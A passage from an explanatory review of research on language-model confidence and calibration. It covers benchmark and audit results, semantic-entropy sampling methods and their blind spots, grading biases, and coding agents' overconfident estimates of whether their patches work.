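- Unknowable facts: what colour was the kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026?

Each model answered every question three times. The main measure is the Brier score. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. A human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

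The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence estimates. A model with accuracy *a* could score *a*(1 − *a*) by stating *a* as its confidence in every answer, so the table includes that figure for comparison.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if confidence always equalled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
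| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, but more of Gemini's score came from accuracy. The volunteer got fewer answers right than either model but scored nearly as well by judging well which answers to doubt. The volunteer also had the lowest ECE, 0.053, though one person is weak evidence about people in general.

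Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the baseline for a guesser who is right a quarter of the time. A model with a different accuracy can miss that baseline and still give useful estimates. Claude Opus 4.1 missed it narrowly, but did better than it would have by saying 67% every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than a constant estimate. Nearly all its confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether the answer was right.

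The finding that newer models are not always better calibrated is also due to Flash-Lite, which did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models tested. It was the only exception to a strong trend. Each new version of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet had a lower Brier score than the one before, and Gemini Pro improved from 0.213 to 0.103 between versions 2.5 and 3.1. Flash-Lite is a smaller model, and the test included no earlier Flash-Lite, so its size may matter more than its release date. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort.

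On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% but were right much more often than that, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. This underconfidence is fairly harmless, because it leads users to check answers that turn out to be right.

### The September 2026 audit of question-answering agents

ConfidenceBench lists the possible answers, but an agent working with documents has to find the evidence and put an answer together. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models from six companies on 41 questions about a synthetic collection of finance and insurance documents. To answer whether a fund may increase a holding, for example, the agent must find the fund's current value and the clause in its rules that limits how much it can put into one investment.

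The agents searched the files with software tools, then gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The folder contained only the relevant documents in one condition and many irrelevant ones as well in the other. Each model answered every question three times in each condition.

With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90 for all 123 answers. Its average was 98.5, and it was right on 82.9%. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated less than 90 for 26 of its 123 answers. On the other 97, it averaged 94.5 and was right on 94.8%. Results for the full folder, leaving out the few answers without a numerical confidence, were:

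| Model | Answers stated at 90 or more | Their average confidence | Share of them right | Right among answers stated below 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 118 | 98.4 | 81.4% | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 103 | 99.0 | 79.6% | 1 of 11 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 101 | 97.4 | 78.2% | 12 of 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 85 | 93.1 | 91.8% | 21 of 37 |
| Fable 5 | 81 | 93.5 | 88.9% | 23 of 37 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 76 | 94.0 | 93.4% | 20 of 47 |

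The spread in stated confidence affects how well a user can choose which answers to check. A user who checked every answer for which Qwen3.8-Max stated a confidence below 90% would check 47 answers and catch 27 of its 32 errors. The same rule would catch only 4 of GPT-5.6-sol's 26 errors, because that model hardly ever stated a confidence below 90%.

A model that does well on one confidence test can still be overconfident on another. The preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for first place on ConfidenceBench. In the audit, when given only the relevant documents, Gemini-3.1-Pro stated an average confidence of 99.9%, but 85.2% of its answers were correct.

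The size of these gaps depends partly on the grading. A program marked an answer right if it contained the expected text or number, so it marked some correct answers wrong because they used a different date format or abbreviation. Accepting such variants changed 46 of nearly 1,500 verdicts from wrong to right. Sánchez also found that two of the questions were defective. Across all six models with the full folder, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more, but a provisional regrading reduced this to about 50%. GPT-5.6-sol may therefore be less overconfident than it appears. The grading doesn't affect the narrow spread of its confidence estimates.

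### Overconfidence in a model's own responses

In their June 2026 study, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) is higher when an answer appears in the assistant's turn of a chat than in the user's. They also tested stated percentages by asking models for their confidence, from 0% to 100%, in the same MMLU answers placed in each turn. Across six open models, the stated percentage averaged 18.1 points higher for answers in the assistant's turn. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama to 35.4 for the larger Qwen. For GPT-5.2, it was 11.2 points.

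Average expected calibration error (ECE) for stated percentages was 0.393 in the base models and 0.608 in the assistant versions when the answer was in the assistant's own turn. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered it to 0.429, which removed about five-sixths of the increase from post-training but less than a third of the total error. The confidences for the four options of a question should add up to 100%, but even with the answers in the user's turn, the average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence.

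The researchers assigned all four options to the assistant in turn, so the experiment measures the effect of appearing to have given an answer rather than actually giving one. Some of the difference may come from the prompts' wording, since one said "your answer" and the other "the answer". Kim and Kang supplied answers without attributing them to anyone. Stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it leaned towards wrong answers that the model itself had given. That bias comes from the answer's content, so changing the apparent author can't remove it.

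### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that confident errors persist partly because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by admitting uncertainty. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will rank above the one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

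They propose announcing a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score under right-or-wrong grading | Expected score with a 3-point penalty |
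|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.70 × 3 = −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 |

Under this scoring rule, answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 75%. A model's choice to answer or not can show whether its confidence is above 75%, but not what the confidence is. The Brier score, where lower is better, can reward a model for stating an accurate percentage. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while stating 99% gives 0.39.

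The argument explains why models guess, but it doesn't explain as well why they state 98% confidence. Right-or-wrong grading penalises a model for withholding an answer, but a model could answer every question and write an honest "30%" beside each guess without losing a point, though it wouldn't gain one either. Kalai and colleagues also don't test whether changing the benchmarks would make models more candid.

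### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Training can make stated confidence much more accurate on familiar kinds of question. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sampled several answers to each training question and recorded how many agreed with the most common one. With an answer key, they worked out how often answers with each level of agreement were right. They then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer and state that accuracy as its confidence. The results for GPT-4.1-mini, trained on the first three question sets together, were:

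| Test | Used in training? | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | Yes | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Trivia | Yes | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Medical questions | No | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Legal questions | No | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

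All the test questions were new to the model, but the gains were much larger on the subjects used in training. On TruthfulQA, the model ranked its answers better after training, but its calibration got worse. The training also didn't help the model choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on both tasks together reduced ECE on the three unfamiliar sets to between 0.13 and 0.15, but ECE on TruthfulQA was still worse than before training.

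Using the answer key improved calibration but had little effect on ranking. When Steyvers and colleagues trained the model to state the raw level of agreement, without using the answer key, its expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU-Pro was 0.31 instead of 0.04, while its AUROC was about the same.

Calibration can fail to carry over to new questions if they are easier or harder than the training questions. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction, where its median accuracy across question types was 21%. They then tested it on questions with several correct answers, where the median was 65%, and its stated confidences were too low. Their Brier score was still 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen using the training questions. On multiplication and division, the trained model did no better than the constant.

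*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) reports better transfer with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers measured how much the model's sampled answers varied in meaning, used labels to convert this into a probability of error, and rewarded the model for stating a number close to that probability. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.420 to 0.072 on the kinds of factual question used in training, and from 0.322 to 0.032 on GSM8K, which was not used in that training.

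Another copy of the model, trained for comparison with a reward based on the Brier score of each stated probability, had an ECE of 0.157 on the factual questions but 0.333 on GSM8K, no better than before training. A scoring rule that favours honest probabilities on the training questions evidently doesn't guarantee them on other questions. Both trained versions had an AUROC of 0.67 on GSM8K, so they ranked answers equally well and differed only in how closely their stated probabilities matched their accuracy. The better match may be partly luck, since the comparison used one small model and one unfamiliar test.

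## Sampling many answers and measuring how far they agree

A user can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. The simplest version is self-consistency, which returns the most common answer and treats its share of the samples as the confidence. This requires no labels, token probabilities, or stated confidence from the model, but the model must generate a full answer for each sample.

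Counting works for numbers and option letters, but not for free text, where a model may word the same answer in several ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy to solve this problem in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). It measures how widely the sampled answers are spread after a program groups them by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested it on a larger scale in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024).

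### How semantic entropy works

The model first answers the question about ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. In the 2023 tests, a moderate temperature (the setting that controls randomness) worked best. Raising the temperature made the answers less accurate, but at low temperatures they were too alike.

A second model then groups the answers. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found their classifier about 92.7% accurate on trivia and 95.5% accurate on questions about a supplied passage. The two-way rule can be too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The year alone doesn't imply the full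 date, so the program put them in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups. With p(c) for the share of answers in group c:

entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

If ten answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the entropy is

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

in units called nats. The top-two gap is 0.6 − 0.3, or 0.3. Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero, whether they are right or wrong.

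| How ten answers split | Share of the most common answer | Top-two gap | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.23 |
| Ten different answers | 0.1 | 0 | 2.30 |

The three measures can rank questions differently. An even split between two answers has lower entropy than the 6, 3, 1 split, but its most common answer has a smaller share.

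A user can't convert an entropy of 0.90 into a probability that the answer is right without a record of how often past answers with that entropy were right. The share of answers in each group has the same limitation. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a prompt about a patient for which a model gives "urgent review" 45% and "immediate escalation" 15%. Rewording the prompt might change these to 20% and 40%. Grouping the two phrases gives 60% for urgent care both times, but comparison with known cases might show that the true probability is 51%.

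If token probabilities are available, the program can weight each answer by its probability instead of counting all answers equally. Farquhar and colleagues found that plain counting worked about as well.

### The 2023 and 2024 tests

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of base models from Meta. On the largest model they tested, with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia and 0.77 on questions about a passage. Ten answers to a trivia question contained 1.89 different meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on trivia, so most of the benefit came from grouping the answers by meaning.

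The *Nature* study used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Farquhar and colleagues gave each model 400 questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They left out the supporting passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors with them. Each model gave one answer at a low temperature, which GPT-4 marked right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. It then gave ten more at a higher temperature, from which the researchers computed the entropy. The average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of model and question set were:

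| Method | AUROC | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | No |
| P(True), with the sampled answers listed in the prompt | 0.698 | Yes, up to 20 graded answers |
| Entropy of the token sequences, without grouping by meaning | 0.691 | No |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 | Yes |

Semantic entropy beat two methods that used labels, and its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. But these results are for models from 2023. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues expected it to become more competitive in more capable models.

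They also adapted the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and a program broke these into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three times. The researchers used questions rather than new biographies because a new biography might describe the person's family where the original described their career. They computed the entropy of each question's answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions. This found false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of the method's mistakes came from poorly targeted questions.

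### GPT-4 on 191 clinical cases

Kotelanski, Gallo and colleagues (2023), in *Methods to Estimate Large Language Model Confidence*, used the same questions to compare two measures of confidence, the agreement among a model's sampled answers and the confidence it states. They gave GPT-4 the 191 most recent Case Records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which describe difficult cases and then give an expert's diagnosis. For each case, GPT-4 reasoned its way to a diagnosis 11 times. One researcher grouped similar diagnoses by hand, such as "Lyme disease-induced heart block" and "Lyme disease-induced carditis", and a physician edited the groups. Two physicians then graded the answers without seeing each other's grades, and a third settled disagreements.

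The most common diagnosis was right in 80 cases, or 42%. Its share of the 11 runs distinguished right diagnoses from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77. When the researchers showed GPT-4 its diagnosis and asked for the percentage chance that it was right, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71. It averaged 79% for right diagnoses and 64% for wrong ones, both well above the overall accuracy of 42%. Response length had an AUROC of only 0.59. Kotelanski and colleagues had expected longer responses to be right more often, but the wrong ones were longer, by an average of 13 characters in about 1,100.

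GPT-4's most common diagnosis was never right when it appeared in only two or three of the 11 runs. Even when all 11 runs agreed, the diagnosis was right only about 75% of the time. Kotelanski and colleagues conclude that physicians can trust responses with high or complete agreement, but an error rate of about one in four is too high for that.

### Errors a model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D (wrong) on the next. Sampling exposes this kind of error because the answer changes between runs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect a misconception that the model learned in training and repeats every time.

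In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They compared a model's preferred answer to each question with 15 further samples, and counted a wrong answer as a repeated error if all 16 had the same meaning. They then tested several methods on two collections of answers, one whose wrong answers were all repeated errors and one whose wrong answers all varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROCs for four models on trivia and school science questions.

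| Method | Errors that varied | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

On repeated errors, semantic entropy was usually worse than chance, because the wrong answers hardly varied while some of the right ones did. That result follows almost automatically from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. The other methods' lower scores are more informative, because none of those methods counts agreement between samples. P(True) and the probe still caught some repeated errors, so they can supplement sampling.

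Repeated errors are fairly common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that for about 12% of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's wrong answers on one question set, all ten samples were identical. Larger models don't seem to make fewer repeated errors. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that varying errors became much rarer with size, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Suppose a small model makes 30 varying errors and 10 repeated ones, and a large model makes 10 of each. The large model makes fewer errors, but sampling would miss half of them instead of a quarter.

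A different model often doesn't make the same error. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one.

Missing information can also produce repeated errors. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, had GPT-4o-mini answer 400 questions ten times with the passage that contained the answer and ten times without it. On 41 questions (10.2%), the model was always right with the passage and gave the same wrong answer all ten times without it. On 175 others that it always got right with the passage, its answers varied without it, so sampling gave some warning.

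The study also shows why the share of the most common answer is a poor substitute for the probability that the answer is correct. On 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy without it was 5%, but the most common answer still had an average share of 52%. Entropy followed the loss of accuracy more closely, partly because questions were included only if they had high entropy without the passage. Entropy explained at most 5.7 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy than the share did.

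### Ambiguous questions and questions with several right answers

One of the 41 questions was "What does AFC stand for?" The passage was about the Super Bowl, so the expected answer was "American Football Conference". Without the passage, GPT-4o-mini answered "Asian Football Confederation" every time. This counted as an error, but it is correct under another reading of the question. A user could have solved the problem by saying which sport they meant.

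Questions with several right answers have the opposite effect. Suppose someone asks for a desert animal, and four of ten samples name a camel, three a scorpion and three a fennec fox. The entropy is 1.09 nats, higher than for the 6, 3, 1 split, even though all ten answers are right.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, separated these cases with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one asked for any one of several right answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. For the incomplete question, only a request for clarification counted as right, and the models almost never asked for one.

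The researchers scored each method by discarding the answers it rated most uncertain and measuring the quality of the rest. Their score, the prediction rejection ratio, is 0 for discarding answers at random and 1 for discarding them in the best possible order. The averages for five models, including GPT-4.1, were:

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three kinds mixed |
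|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Number of different meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods in the study did worse when some questions were ambiguous or had several right answers. When a question had several right answers, correct responses got higher uncertainty scores. On ambiguous questions, the models often kept answering the same reading of the question, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Entropy alone doesn't show whether a user should look up the answer because the model lacks knowledge, accept any of several right answers, or clarify an ambiguous question.

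On questions with one right answer, stated confidence slightly outperformed semantic entropy on average, but it scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B. The advantage that sampling had in 2024 may therefore not hold for more capable models on clear questions. The study included no reasoning models.

### What ten samples miss

Ten samples can also agree by chance. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the ten samples will include it. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) showed that entropy computed from ten samples is usually too low, because they miss some of the meanings the model could produce.

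Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the diversity of species from a small catch. They use the species they caught only once to estimate how many they missed. In the 6, 3, 1 example, one of the ten answers has a meaning that appears only once, so the estimated chance that an eleventh answer would have a new meaning is 1/10. The coverage, C, is the remaining 0.9. A standard correction, with n for the number of samples, is

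entropy = −Σ C p(c) ln[C p(c)] / (1 − [1 − C p(c)]ⁿ)

Multiplying by C reserves some probability for meanings that did not appear in the samples. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that probability would appear at least once in n samples, so dividing by it gives rare meanings more weight. The corrected entropy is 0.33 + 0.37 + 0.35, or about 1.06 nats instead of 0.90.

McCabe and colleagues developed a version of semantic entropy that better estimates the number of different meanings among a model's possible answers. They measured its error against the entropy of 100 samples. On biomedical questions, it reduced the mean squared error from 1.64–2.04, depending on the model, to 0.69–0.83.

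Estimating entropy more accurately doesn't help much in finding wrong answers, because AUROC depends only on how the answers rank. In *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026), five corrected entropy estimates had average AUROCs within about 0.0006 of one another, all slightly higher than that of ordinary semantic entropy. The best method in that test estimated the number of different meanings without computing entropy.

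When all ten answers have the same meaning, no meaning appears only once, so C is 1 and the corrected entropy is still zero. Taking more samples helps if the model sometimes gives another answer. With 50 samples, the chance of missing an answer that it gives 10% of the time falls to about 0.5%. But if the model always makes the same error, more samples won't reveal it.

### How a biased grader distorts the comparison

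The right-or-wrong labels used to compute an AUROC usually come from a program that compares each answer with a reference. If the program makes mistakes at random, every method's AUROC tends to move towards 0.5. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that mistakes related to a method's own scores are more harmful, because they can make that method look better or worse than it is.

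ROUGE-L, a common grading measure, can fail a correct answer because it is longer than the reference. It scores the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. In "The capital of France is Paris", one of the six words matches, so the precision is 1/6, the recall is 1, and the combined score is 2 × (1/6) / (1/6 + 1), or about 0.29. If the pass mark is 0.3, this answer is counted as wrong.

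Some uncertainty methods also depend on length. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it tends to fall as the answer gets longer. Suppose a model gives 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and half of each are long. Length then predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks the 50 long correct answers as wrong, all 50 answers it marks correct are short, and 100 of the 150 it marks wrong are long. The measured AUROC rises to 0.83, even though long answers are no more likely to be wrong than short ones.

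Santilli and colleagues found this effect when they tested eight uncertainty methods with seven kinds of grader, on four models and four question sets. Answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty methods when the graders were based on word overlap, but it came last when the grader was a language model. Four people also graded 450 answers. They agreed with one another at a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 to 0.86, and the language model agreed with them at 0.80 to 0.85. ROUGE-L's agreement with them was only about 0.2 with a pass mark of 0.3, and zero with a pass mark of 0.5.

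In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues graded answers using ROUGE-L with a pass mark of 0.3. Their trivia results are less exposed to this problem than the figures suggest, because the reference answers were short and the results held up under other grading rules, including exact matching. The *Nature* study used GPT-4 to grade its sentence-length answers and checked a sample of the grades by hand. A language model grader can also be biased, so Santilli and colleagues recommend comparing it with human graders before using it on a new kind of question. In the clinical study, physicians graded all the diagnoses.

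## Coding agents predicting whether their patches work

Measuring agreement among samples is harder with software than with short answers. Two patches, or changes to a program's code, can differ in almost every line and still fix the same bug, and an agent may take 15 minutes to write each one. A developer can instead ask a model how likely a patch is to work. Researchers can check this estimate by running the patch against tests the agent never sees and counting it as correct if it passes.

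*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected such estimates for 100 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro. In each task, which comes from the history of a real software project, an agent must fix a fault or add a feature. The changes average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%.

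### What the estimating agent could see

For each task, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success. Kaddour and colleagues call this P(IS), "probability that I succeed", by analogy with P(IK) in Anthropic's 2022 tests. The estimating agent could read files and search the code, but its access was read-only, to keep it from seeing test results. What else it saw depended on the stage:

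| Stage | What the estimating agent saw |
|---|---|
| Before the work | The task description and the original code |
| During the work | The working agent's steps so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run |
| After the work | The task description, the patch and the code with the patch applied |
| After the work, looking for bugs | The same material, with an instruction to search for faults before giving an estimate |

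### Predicted and actual success

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

All three models were badly overconfident. A developer who accepted every patch whose ordinary estimate after the work was 70% or more would have accepted 72% of the failed patches. All the estimates in the table had Brier scores above 0.25, which is worse than the score of exactly 0.25 from stating 50% for every task.

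The estimates also did little to separate working patches from failed ones. The AUROCs were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper gives them:

| | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

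For every model, the estimate made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than the ordinary estimate made afterwards, even though the agent had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. For example, one task asked for a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it doubted that anyone could find the exact name of a setting in Chromium, which qutebrowser is built on, without outside documentation. After the work, the reviewer saw a tidy patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

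The intervals are too wide to establish this pattern. Even with no real difference, the earlier estimate would come out ahead for all three models about one time in eight. The chance is higher if the models' results are related, as they may well be, since all three attempted the same 100 tasks.

### Falling confidence during the work

| | Average estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run | AUROC at the same points |
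|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Average confidence fell as the work went on, but the average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within five percentage points of each other, so the decline would not have helped a developer stop bad runs early. Claude's estimates fell by 46 points on successful runs and 38 on failed ones, so a larger drop was, if anything, a weak sign of success.

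GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.32 to 0.19 during the run, but only because its average estimate moved closer to 35%. Its AUROC stayed near chance. Gemini's AUROC rose to 0.64, but with only 22 successful runs, this may be noise.

### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

An ordinary reviewer tends to look for signs that a patch is right, so Kaddour and colleagues told another reviewer to look for unhandled cases and other faults before estimating the probability that the patch works.

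One patch shows how looking for bugs can help. The task was to make the search results of Open Library, an online book catalogue, include a book's identifier in Project Runeberg, a digital library. The patch added one line, which put the identifier on the list of fields that the program requests from its search engine. The ordinary reviewer noticed that identifiers from other libraries were on the same list and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later function, which builds the reply to the user, copies only certain fields and leaves this one out, so the program would fetch the identifier and then drop it. This reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance of working, and the patch failed.

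The instruction doesn't always work. On another failed patch, it lowered the estimate only from 92% to 85%. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

Looking for bugs improved calibration for all three models, but this doesn't mean that the reviewers became better at finding faults. Lowering every estimate by the same amount could have had a similar effect, without changing AUROC. To tell the difference, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on working and failed patches:

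| | Fall on working patches | Fall on failed patches | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

For GPT, the instruction lowered all the estimates by about the same amount and added no useful information. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but fitting a curve to the ordinary estimates and the known outcomes reduced it to 0.01. A developer with enough labels can correct GPT's overconfidence more easily by fitting a curve, although the curve wouldn't help identify the bad patches. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on failed patches, which suggests that the search found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

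### When all three models agreed

Comparing models didn't solve the problem either, because agreement gave no protection against optimism that the models shared. If estimates above 50% count as predictions of success, all three models made the same prediction before the work on 87% of the tasks. Only 13% of these shared predictions were right, or about 11 tasks. This low figure partly reflects a strict test. Each model was predicting its own attempt, and the predictions were mostly of success, so a shared prediction was presumably right only if all three attempts succeeded. That could happen on at most 22% of the tasks, which was Gemini's success rate.

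When the reviewers looked for bugs, the three models agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those agreements were right.

### How far the hidden tests can be trusted

Hidden test results don't always show whether a patch is correct. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Some tests reject working patches because they require details the task description never mentions, while others check too little and pass incomplete patches. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that a panel flagged 35% of the 731 public tasks for overly specific tests.

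This could account for some of the measured overconfidence. In the extreme case, suppose that 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and that the tests rejected a working patch from every model on each of them. The true success rates would then be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. These are still below the average estimates after the work (73%, 77% and 61%), but only slightly for GPT and Claude. The real correction must be smaller, since some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient. Wrong labels also make it harder to measure how well the estimates rank patches.

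Measured overconfidence also depends on how many tasks a model solves. A model that always stated 75% would look 40 points overconfident if it solved 35% of the tasks, and perfectly calibrated if it solved 75%. OpenAI notes that the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Newer models could look much better calibrated on this benchmark without being any better at recognising their failures.

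### Estimates after every step

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) had already found similar overconfidence in earlier models. It tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older collection whose tests have similar flaws. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It estimated its chance of success after each call and again after submitting its work.

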